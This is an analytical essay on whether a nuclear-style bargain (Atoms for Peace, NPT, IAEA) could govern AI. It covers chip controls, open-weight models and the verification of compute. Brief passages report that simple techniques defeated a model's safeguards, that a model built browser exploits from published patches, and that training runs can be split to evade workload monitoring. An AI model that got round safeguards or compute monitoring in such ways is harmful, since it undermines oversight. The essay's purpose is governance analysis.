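# Does the Atoms for Peace bargain fit AI?

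## What was the Atoms for Peace bargain, and who wants one for AI?

Atoms for Peace was an American policy that President Dwight Eisenhower announced to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The United States would help other countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research. In exchange, those countries would not use what they received to make weapons and would accept inspection. Over the next two decades, the offer grew into much of the system that still governs civilian nuclear technology, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

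Several writers now propose a similar exchange for advanced artificial intelligence, in which states would accept safety rules in return for access to AI's benefits. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of them focus on other parts of that history, such as the arms race or the wartime bomb project. The Atoms for Peace bargain depended on some particular facts about uranium.

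### The nuclear bargain

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while bombs generally use about 90 per cent. The same kind of plant can produce both, and reaching 5 per cent takes more than half the work of reaching 90. Plutonium forms inside any running uranium reactor, and a chemical plant can separate it from the used fuel. Nuclear technology is therefore dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses, and a country with a civilian programme is already part of the way to a bomb.

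The United States first responded to this problem with secrecy. In 1946 Congress barred the sharing of most nuclear know-how, even with Britain. The same year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. Secrecy did not stop other countries from building the bomb either. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain followed in 1952, and the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device four months before Eisenhower spoke.

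So the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect, but it still had a lead it could bargain with. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The motives were mixed. Material in the pool could not go into bombs, and Eisenhower wrote in a diary that December that the United States could spare more than the Soviet Union could. Hatz and a co-author, in their introduction to two essays on the programme, describe it as both a grand bargain and a Cold War strategy that reinforced American technological leadership and contained Soviet influence.

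The pool never became the main source of nuclear supplies. In 1954 Congress allowed the government to export reactors, fuel and training to any country that signed an agreement for cooperation. Each recipient guaranteed that it would not use the supplied goods for weapons or any other military purpose. Turkey signed the first agreement in 1955, and dozens of countries followed. The Soviet Union ran a similar programme for its allies.

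That promise covered only the goods supplied. A recipient made no promise about uranium it found or reactors it built itself. The early recipients got reactors in the 1950s without renouncing nuclear weapons. That commitment came with the later treaty.

The IAEA began work in 1957 with a dual mandate to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to military use. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting for nuclear material, monitoring it and inspecting the places that hold it. In the early years, they covered only the specific items that a state had agreed to submit.

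The general renunciation of nuclear weapons came with the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, whether imported or produced at home. They keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and can claim help with it. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their arsenals but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. More than sixteen years passed between the Atoms for Peace offer and the treaty taking effect, and in that time the technology spread under the earlier, weaker promise. India, which had received Canadian and American help and never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

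### What would play the part of uranium?

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good enough. Training takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Running the finished model takes far less compute per use. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on suitable hardware, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight".

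*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists three inputs to AI: algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are fairly easy to copy, share or steal, but chips are physical objects made through a supply chain with several chokepoints. For that reason, most proposals for a nuclear-style bargain treat compute as the counterpart of uranium, although model weights have no good nuclear counterpart.

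### Chips for Peace

The proposal closest to Eisenhower's is Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024). O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI as Eisenhower used the American lead in nuclear technology. The plan covers only large-scale dangers from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The two dangers that get the most attention are that someone uses a model to help make a pathogen and that people lose control of AI agents they have given serious responsibilities.

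Members would make three commitments. The first is to regulate frontier AI at home, under a common standard aimed narrowly at preventing global catastrophe. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release. If a model had any, clear rules would determine whether and how its developer could deploy it. Each state could treat all other models as it liked, because the agreement would not cover them. Governments would identify the relevant developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing, which would leave most AI work alone.

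Members would also share benefits. States that stand to gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially in the Global South. O'Keefe's options include subsidised access to finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training of local experts, and cash. He wants the receiving states to lead in saying what they would find attractive, partly because many feel the IAEA's aid programmes fell short and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

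Under the remaining commitment, nonproliferation, members would act together to keep high-risk systems away from states outside the agreement. They would require security measures against the theft of model weights and coordinate export controls on chips, and perhaps later on cloud computing and dangerous models. More speculatively, they might equip exported chips with mechanisms that block certain uses. O'Keefe expects this part to resemble CoCom at first, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

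The three commitments depend on one another. Benefit sharing compensates states for regulating their industries and refusing to sell to outsiders. Nonproliferation stops outsiders from undercutting the members that regulate. Regulation gives the exclusion of outsiders a public purpose; without it, the other two commitments would amount to a trade bloc that also provides aid. Member states would negotiate standards, a central body would issue them, and each state would write them into its own law. Expert inspections, mutual review and the intelligence services of powerful members would catch lapses. A state that cheated would risk expulsion, which would end its access to frontier chips and software.

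Despite its name, O'Keefe's proposal is closer to the NPT than to the agreements of the 1950s. A member's duties would cover all frontier AI in its territory, including systems built without outside help. O'Keefe is asking from the start for the kind of general commitment that the nuclear system lacked until 1970.

He concedes that AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop and nobody can simply copy it for AI. He says nobody knows whether monitoring and enforcement are possible for AI on terms that states would accept. He also acknowledges that the scheme works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith, and that both conditions become less likely once governments see AI as a matter of national security. Arms control bodies have always been short of money.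 Badly designed benefit sharing could make things worse if a state took the chips and the model weights and then left the agreement.

O'Keefe's most serious concession is about China. He says the ability to shut states out of the chip supply "undergirds the whole agreement", and he accepts that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China were a member. A framework that begins as an alliance of democracies may therefore work only if it admits its main rival.

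### An agency or a club

Other writers want to borrow a different part of the nuclear system, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became widely known in 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for a similar international oversight body. In the academic proposals that Hatz surveys, the agency would set standards, conduct technical research, promote safe use and carry out safeguards. Most of the writers in Hatz's survey are doubtful about the idea. Critics point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and changes faster than institutions do. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear development, and no event has produced agreement about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did about the bomb's. Many writers recommend combining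 functions from several bodies, including the organisations for civil aviation and climate science.

An agency provides only the inspection half of a bargain. "NPT+", a model that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, also includes what other states get in return. A few powers would keep the most advanced AI, prevent its spread and agree norms for its use among themselves. They would compensate everyone else with economic help and with access to AI through online interfaces, without handing over the model weights. Much of the model's appeal is that great powers would not have to submit to inspections as invasive as those the IAEA carries out in smaller states, which they have never done. Violations would also matter less, since the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon upsets the balance of power far less than the first did.

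The same feature causes the model's weaknesses. It would divide the world into haves and have-nots, as the NPT did. Excluded states would resent what they had to give up, firms inside the club would lobby to sell to them, and great powers would be tempted to ignore violations by friendly states. NPT+ also would not restrain the race among its members. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would suffice only if the temptation to take dangerous risks fades as AI improves, as it did with warheads once each side could survive a first strike and retaliate. They regard that as an open question.

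Hatz and a co-author would base the bargain on "if-then commitments", under which development may continue unless tests show that a model has crossed an agreed threshold of dangerous capability, which would trigger restrictions. They argue that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, and that restricting chips could deepen geopolitical divides or provoke the very race the restrictions are meant to prevent. If-then commitments would work without a monopoly on hardware, but they depend on thresholds that people can define and tests that they can trust.

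### Where the politics stands

Scholars, lawyers and a few company founders want a bargain. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have agreed to talk. In September 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials from the two countries had just held a dialogue on AI, while Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI. Days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what sort of incident would justify using the channel. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and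 understandings* (2026), includes the same two items and gives no more detail.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Trump warned during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

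None of this trades access for restraint. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent told the same interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Eisenhower, by contrast, relaxed US controls and asked for promises in return. Chips for Peace would depend on US control over chips, which Washington is now using without offering anything in return. China is making an offer, but neither government has announced any safety conditions attached to it.

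### What a transferable bargain needs

Hatz argues that the large differences between AI and nuclear technology often do not matter. Across the 43 works, she finds that the comparison is useful in ways that don't require a close resemblance. It supplies concepts such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an adaptation of mutual assured destruction in which rivals deter each other from a bid for dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. It also supplies warnings, such as the fate of the Baruch Plan, which suggests that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. Finally, it widens the range of options, because statesmen seriously discussed international ownership of a technology in the 1940s and people can discuss it again.

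This is a fair reply to critics who dismiss the analogy outright, though the sample favours it. Hatz included only works that draw explicitly on the nuclear case to inform AI and left out those that did not engage with it closely enough, so authors who thought the comparison worthless had little chance of appearing. She also acknowledges that copying a policy directly requires a closer similarity than these looser uses do. Chips for Peace and NPT+ need that closer similarity because they borrow a working mechanism, which depends on its parts.

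An Atoms for Peace bargain needs an input that suppliers can withhold and that others want but cannot soon make for themselves. Otherwise, the offer gives suppliers no leverage. Outsiders must be able to check how the technology is used, because a promise of peaceful use means little if nobody can tell when a state has broken it. Suppliers must also be able to share the benefits without spreading the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether countries can enjoy AI without receiving the technology itself or its riskiest inputs, and they expect that countries will not tolerate the restrictions if they can't. Finally, the bargain needs an overseer that can promote the technology without compromising its ability to police it, a difficulty built into the IAEA from the start.

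## Can AI chips and models be withheld the way uranium can?

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, specialists in military technology, make the most direct case that AI chips and models can't be withheld the way uranium can. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel that lets some countries have nuclear material for energy and keeps it from others that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI has no such input. They add that AI is far more general than nuclear technology and that its strategic value grows incrementally.

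### A general technology whose value grows by degrees

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the atom's most important use in world politics is still the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them harmless, which is a good reason not to build a bargain around AI as a whole. This objection is weaker against Chips for Peace, which covers only the most capable systems. Nearly every government and company has some use for AI, so an offer to share it has wider appeal. Withholding it is also more expensive, because the supplier's own firms lose customers in every industry at once.

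A state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even a crude, old one changes how other states treat it. Kahn and Horowitz instead compare AI to the combustion engine or electricity, which become more useful as they improve. They accept that superintelligence might one day give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage, but consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

If they are right, any rule that depends on a single threshold is unlikely to work, because no amount of AI corresponds to a first bomb. An offer of supply may still work, because a state that benefits from every additional chip will keep wanting the next shipment, whereas a state with enough fissile material for a deterrent has little need of a supplier's goodwill. Most of the case against the analogy therefore depends on whether suppliers can withhold the technology.

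### Material and files

A supplier that ships ten kilograms of enriched uranium has ten kilograms less, and the recipient can't copy it. Model weights can be copied in minutes, and the owner keeps the original. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, at one byte per parameter. A network link that carries ten gigabits per second would copy it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, copying it over the same link would take about 37 minutes.

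Nuclear secrets also leak, but a leaked bomb design has usually not been enough to build a bomb, because the thief still needs fissile material. A stolen weights file is the finished product, because the training is already done.

In one respect, a model is easier to withhold than uranium. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access over the internet can cut off a customer in seconds, while a uranium supplier can't recall fuel it has delivered. This control lasts only as long as nobody steals the weights and nobody else publishes a model about as good.

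### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

The case for a nuclear-style bargain therefore depends heavily on chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues, including O'Keefe, argue that compute is the easiest of AI's inputs to govern. Large data centres are hard to hide, a seller can refuse a buyer, anyone can measure a chip's capacity, and very few companies make the best chips. In an appendix, they compare compute with uranium stage by stage.

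Enriched uranium and AI models are both produced through a slow, expensive sequence of steps that outsiders could in principle monitor. Mines produce uranium ore, which is processed into a concentrated powder called yellowcake and then enriched to a low or high level. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which ends up either below or above some level of capability. Both sequences also have a measure of quality, which is the level of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips.

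Chips are an imperfect match for uranium. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a chip is closer to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than to the uranium itself, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant. This difference affects the supplier's leverage. A reactor uses up its fuel and needs more, so a supplier can punish a broken promise by stopping deliveries. A chip keeps working for years after the sale, so the supplier's leverage depends on the buyer wanting more or newer chips. That leverage is weaker if the buyer already has enough for its purpose.

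Compute has fewer suppliers, which makes it easier to withhold. The dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. Kahn and Horowitz describe the same concentration, though they doubt it will last. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC depends on those machines and dominates the fabrication of the most advanced chips. The American company Nvidia dominates their design.

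That was the position in mid-2025, and design has since become somewhat less concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing capacity, in one quarter of 2026. However, having more designers does little to reduce concentration earlier in the supply chain, since TSMC has fabricated Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. The finished chips are also concentrated geographically, with 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

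Kahn and Horowitz contrast AI, where knowledge spreads without limit, with nuclear technology, which depends on finite raw materials found in only a few places. The contrast overstates how scarce uranium is, since many countries have the ore. The difficult part is turning it into fissile material, which, like chipmaking, takes specialised machinery and skilled people. North Korea also got around nuclear controls, building up its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. A fair test for chip controls is whether getting around them would be slow and expensive, since uranium controls achieved no more than that.

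### What weakens the hold on chips

The restrictions give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and Kahn and Horowitz expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead so far, but notes that Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap. China has also begun to protect its own hardware technology. On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls that would cover the design of AI processors and the high-speed links that join chips into large clusters, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The proposal suggests that Beijing thinks others would want this technology, but it is weak evidence of how good the chips are or how many China can make.

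Smuggling is harder to measure because successful cases stay hidden. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites one American prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips. Training a top model takes tens of thousands, according to an industry estimate repeated by 玉渊谭天. So one network moved a useful number of chips in eight months, but far fewer than a frontier developer needs. The total across all such networks could be many times larger. Chips are also harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive and don't set off radiation detectors.

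Better algorithms weaken controls in a different way, by reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. Several AI rules use a compute threshold, applying to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. China's draft controls use 10²⁶ as one of their markers. These thresholds stay fixed while training methods improve.

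If a capability takes C operations today and developers become g times more efficient each year, it will take C/gᵗ operations after t years. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The table shows how many operations it would take later at two rates of improvement assumed for illustration.

| Years from now | Twice as efficient each year | Three times as efficient each year |
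|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁵ | 10 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.1 × 10²⁵ |

At the faster rate, it would take a little more than two years before developers could produce the capability without reaching the European threshold. At the slower rate, it would take about three years and four months. A limit on the number of chips would become less effective even faster, because each new generation of chips also performs more operations. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more developers whose models are harmless.

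Measurements of finished models support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from a year earlier or less. Gomes cites figures showing that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Neither number measures training efficiency, so neither can go directly into the table.

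Uranium enrichment became more efficient, but the share of uranium-235 that a practical bomb needs did not fall from year to year. If it had, the fuel in ordinary power reactors would eventually have become bomb material, and inspectors would have had to treat every reactor as a store of it. Sastry and colleagues accept that progress in hardware and software will weaken many controls on compute. They suggest that such controls may determine when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, but not whether it does. Kahn and Horowitz also say that export controls buy time. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and both views are a problem for anyone who wants a lasting treaty, because the NPT has been in force for more than half a century and control over chips may not last nearly that long.

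### When a rival gives the models away

A conditional offer is only as valuable as its advantage over what the other side can get without conditions. For AI, that advantage is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

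Other measures give wider gaps. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading open model in that field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160 on Epoch's index. Two OpenAI models released in March and April score 157 and 162, and the October leaders score 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own evaluations and slightly older open models, and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

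The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public tests may therefore understate the gap. Raschka also notes that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. That additional lead would matter to a government negotiating with the United States only if the offer included access to unreleased models.

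Anthropic has already tried withholding a model. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. They used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had a similar ability, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the timing fits the independent measurements. Withholding the model gave defenders several months to make repairs, but it would have been a poor guarantee for a promise meant to last decades.

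China's draft export controls seem unlikely to end the free supply of models. They cover 23 AI technologies, and one criterion for restricting a model is having more than two trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does. But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and AsiaOne reports simplified licensing for new open-source exports. 玉渊谭天 describes the licences as nearly automatic and says that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, completed the new registration within a week and went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing.

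Beijing could still restrict foreign access to Chinese models. Chinese officials discussed limits on the most advanced ones with several companies in 2026, according to a July Reuters report cited by AsiaOne. A new restriction would apply only to future models, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Those older models would lose value as newer ones surpassed them, so if China stopped publishing its models, an American offer would gradually regain some of its value.

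The draft also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This resembles the first half of Eisenhower's bargain, which offered access to those who joined, but the commentary mentions no safety promise in return. The United States is not withholding everything. Amazon's Ergo is American, and the US government debated a ban on open models this year and decided against one, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

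How much the gap matters to a recipient depends on what it wants to do. For a ministry that needs translation or a company that needs routine coding, a model three months behind the best will usually do, and few governments would accept inspections to get the newer one. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95 per cent of business queries. That is only a forecast, and the remaining 5 per cent could include the most valuable work. For a government defending its networks, six months could matter a great deal. Faster progress also makes each month of lead more valuable, so closing even a short gap can be worth accepting inspections.

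Nuclear suppliers had rivals too, but a rival's reactor couldn't be downloaded the way a published AI model can, and both superpowers eventually had reason to set similar conditions. An AI bargain would probably need the same agreement among suppliers, because neither the United States nor China can make access to a technology conditional while the other publishes something nearly as good.

### Running the models still takes chips

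Defenders of the chokepoint can fairly reply that even a free model needs chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes of memory. One of Nvidia's H200 chips has 141 gigabytes, so holding a single copy takes about 20 of them. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that. A country that wanted the model in its schools, hospitals and offices would need far more. If each copy could serve 500 people at once (an arbitrary figure), a million simultaneous users would require 2,000 copies and 40,000 chips.

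Most countries have nothing close to this. According to a 2024 count cited by Gomes, only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offered the type of chip that AI uses. Countries outside that group can run small models on ordinary servers or send their data to someone else's machines. An offer of computing capacity would be valuable to them even if every model were free. Demand is also likely to grow as people give AI longer tasks, and the supply of new capacity is already doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

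The reply works better for the benefits of AI than for its dangers. Serving a population takes many chips, but a single attack may take very few. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published security fixes for Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, before users had received them. In an offline test, the model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, though the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. No supplier could prevent such a small purchase by controlling chip sales. A state that refused every condition would struggle to provide AI widely to its citizens, but it would still have enough computing power for this kind of attack.

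## Could inspectors check AI use as they check nuclear material?

Supply controls determine who gets a technology. Checking how recipients use it is a separate task, and for nuclear technology much of that task is bookkeeping.

### How nuclear accounting works

The IAEA's "significant quantity" is its estimate of how much nuclear material a state needs for one bomb. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that critics consider these figures too high by a factor of two to eight.

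States declare their nuclear plants and keep accounts of the material in each. For any period, inspectors can then work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If measurements were perfect and nothing had been stolen, the difference between the nuclear material a plant should have and the amount inspectors measure would be zero. The difference is close to zero at a power reactor, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, which have serial numbers. Material is much harder to account for at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel to extract its plutonium. It moves through the plant as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement has an error.

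If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A balance that comes out 40 kg short could reflect measurement error or the theft of enough plutonium for five bombs. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, inspectors who accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it exceeds about 260 kg. Monthly balances help against a sudden theft, since 1 per cent of a month's throughput is less than 7 kg. But a thief could take 1 kg a month, which is well within the measurement error, and have more than enough for a bomb within a year.

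The IAEA makes up for this by watching the material as well as measuring it. Inspectors close containers with seals that show tampering, and they install cameras in storage areas. If the seal is intact and the footage shows nobody opening the store, the last measurement still holds. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Inspectors also compare each building with its declared design to check that nobody has added an unrecorded exit. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, and add visits at random times. They measure many containers roughly, which can reveal a large theft from a few, and measure a random sample precisely, which can reveal small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection. All its verification work in 2022 cost about $150 million.

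### What inspectors caught, missed and could not enforce

Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant under the NPT's safeguards. The failures happened at undeclared sites. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme in buildings next to those inspectors visited, and the agency learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors ask for access to almost any location in a country and take swabs for traces of uranium. The agency still depends heavily on national intelligence services to tell it where to look.

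Inspectors did not find a suspected reactor in Syria before Israel bombed it in 2007. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Its report also noted that Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral. Syria said the barite was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. By then Syria was sliding into civil war, and little diplomacy followed.

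The agency also missed Iran's early secret work, which Iranian whistleblowers exposed. Inspection then worked as intended. Inspectors confirmed the violation, the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and sanctions led to a deal under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspection (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. Inspectors later found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites, partly because of tips from other governments. But as Wasil stresses, the agency can only report what it finds and leave the response to governments.

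Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 board meeting, the only inspections in the country were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium. Just before the strikes, the IAEA put the stock at about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains roughly ten significant quantities of uranium-235. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the agency admitting that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether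 it holds nuclear material.

The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The same article reports that a second war, which began in February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran replied that it will not discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

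### From kilograms to chips

The same arithmetic works for AI, with figures chosen purely for illustration. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and spends 40 per cent of its capacity on useful work. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

If the countries in an agreement together hold 10 million such chips, and the inspectors' count is wrong by 1 per cent, 100,000 chips are unaccounted for. That is enough for three such runs at once, or for a single run in about a month.

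The result looks much like the plutonium example, but the errors have different causes. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so they resemble fuel assemblies more than plutonium in solution. A 1 per cent gap would come from smuggling, false reports of breakage or careless records, and inspectors could in principle keep reducing it. But they would learn less from a complete count of chips than from one of plutonium. Inspectors who find plutonium in a sealed can know it is not in a bomb, but finding a chip in its declared rack would not show them whether it was running a weather forecast or training a model to attack power grids.

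Losing access would also do more harm with AI than with nuclear material. Inspectors who return to Iran can at least measure whatever uranium they are shown. Seventeen months without access to a data centre of 29,000 chips would leave time for five of these runs, and recounting the chips afterwards would reveal none of them.

So an AI inspectorate would have to find the chips, establish what they computed, and judge whether the resulting model is dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, most of which concern where the chips are or what they compute. These are some of the main ones.

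| Task | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Site inspections, trade records, rough monitoring of power use | Chip registries, location checks by software | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Establishing what they computed | Cloud companies' records, workload classification where operators cooperate | Classification that withstands deliberate evasion | Operation counters built for inspection, proof of training |

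### Locating the chips

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than 150 km away, because no signal could travel farther and back in that time. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed one up. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several years. Spoofing is still possible in theory, and smuggled chips may never answer a challenge.

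A registry would track each chip from manufacture to disposal. This is more practical because fewer than two dozen plants made the more advanced kinds of chip in 2023. To find undeclared sites, inspectors could look for heat and heavy electricity use, as intelligence services do when looking for hidden nuclear plants, but they couldn't tell AI training from climate modelling by power readings alone.

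### Establishing what they computed

Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and processor activity. It was right 95 per cent of the time in one set of tests where nobody tried to fool it. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, which is the case that matters for a treaty. A developer can also divide a training run among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

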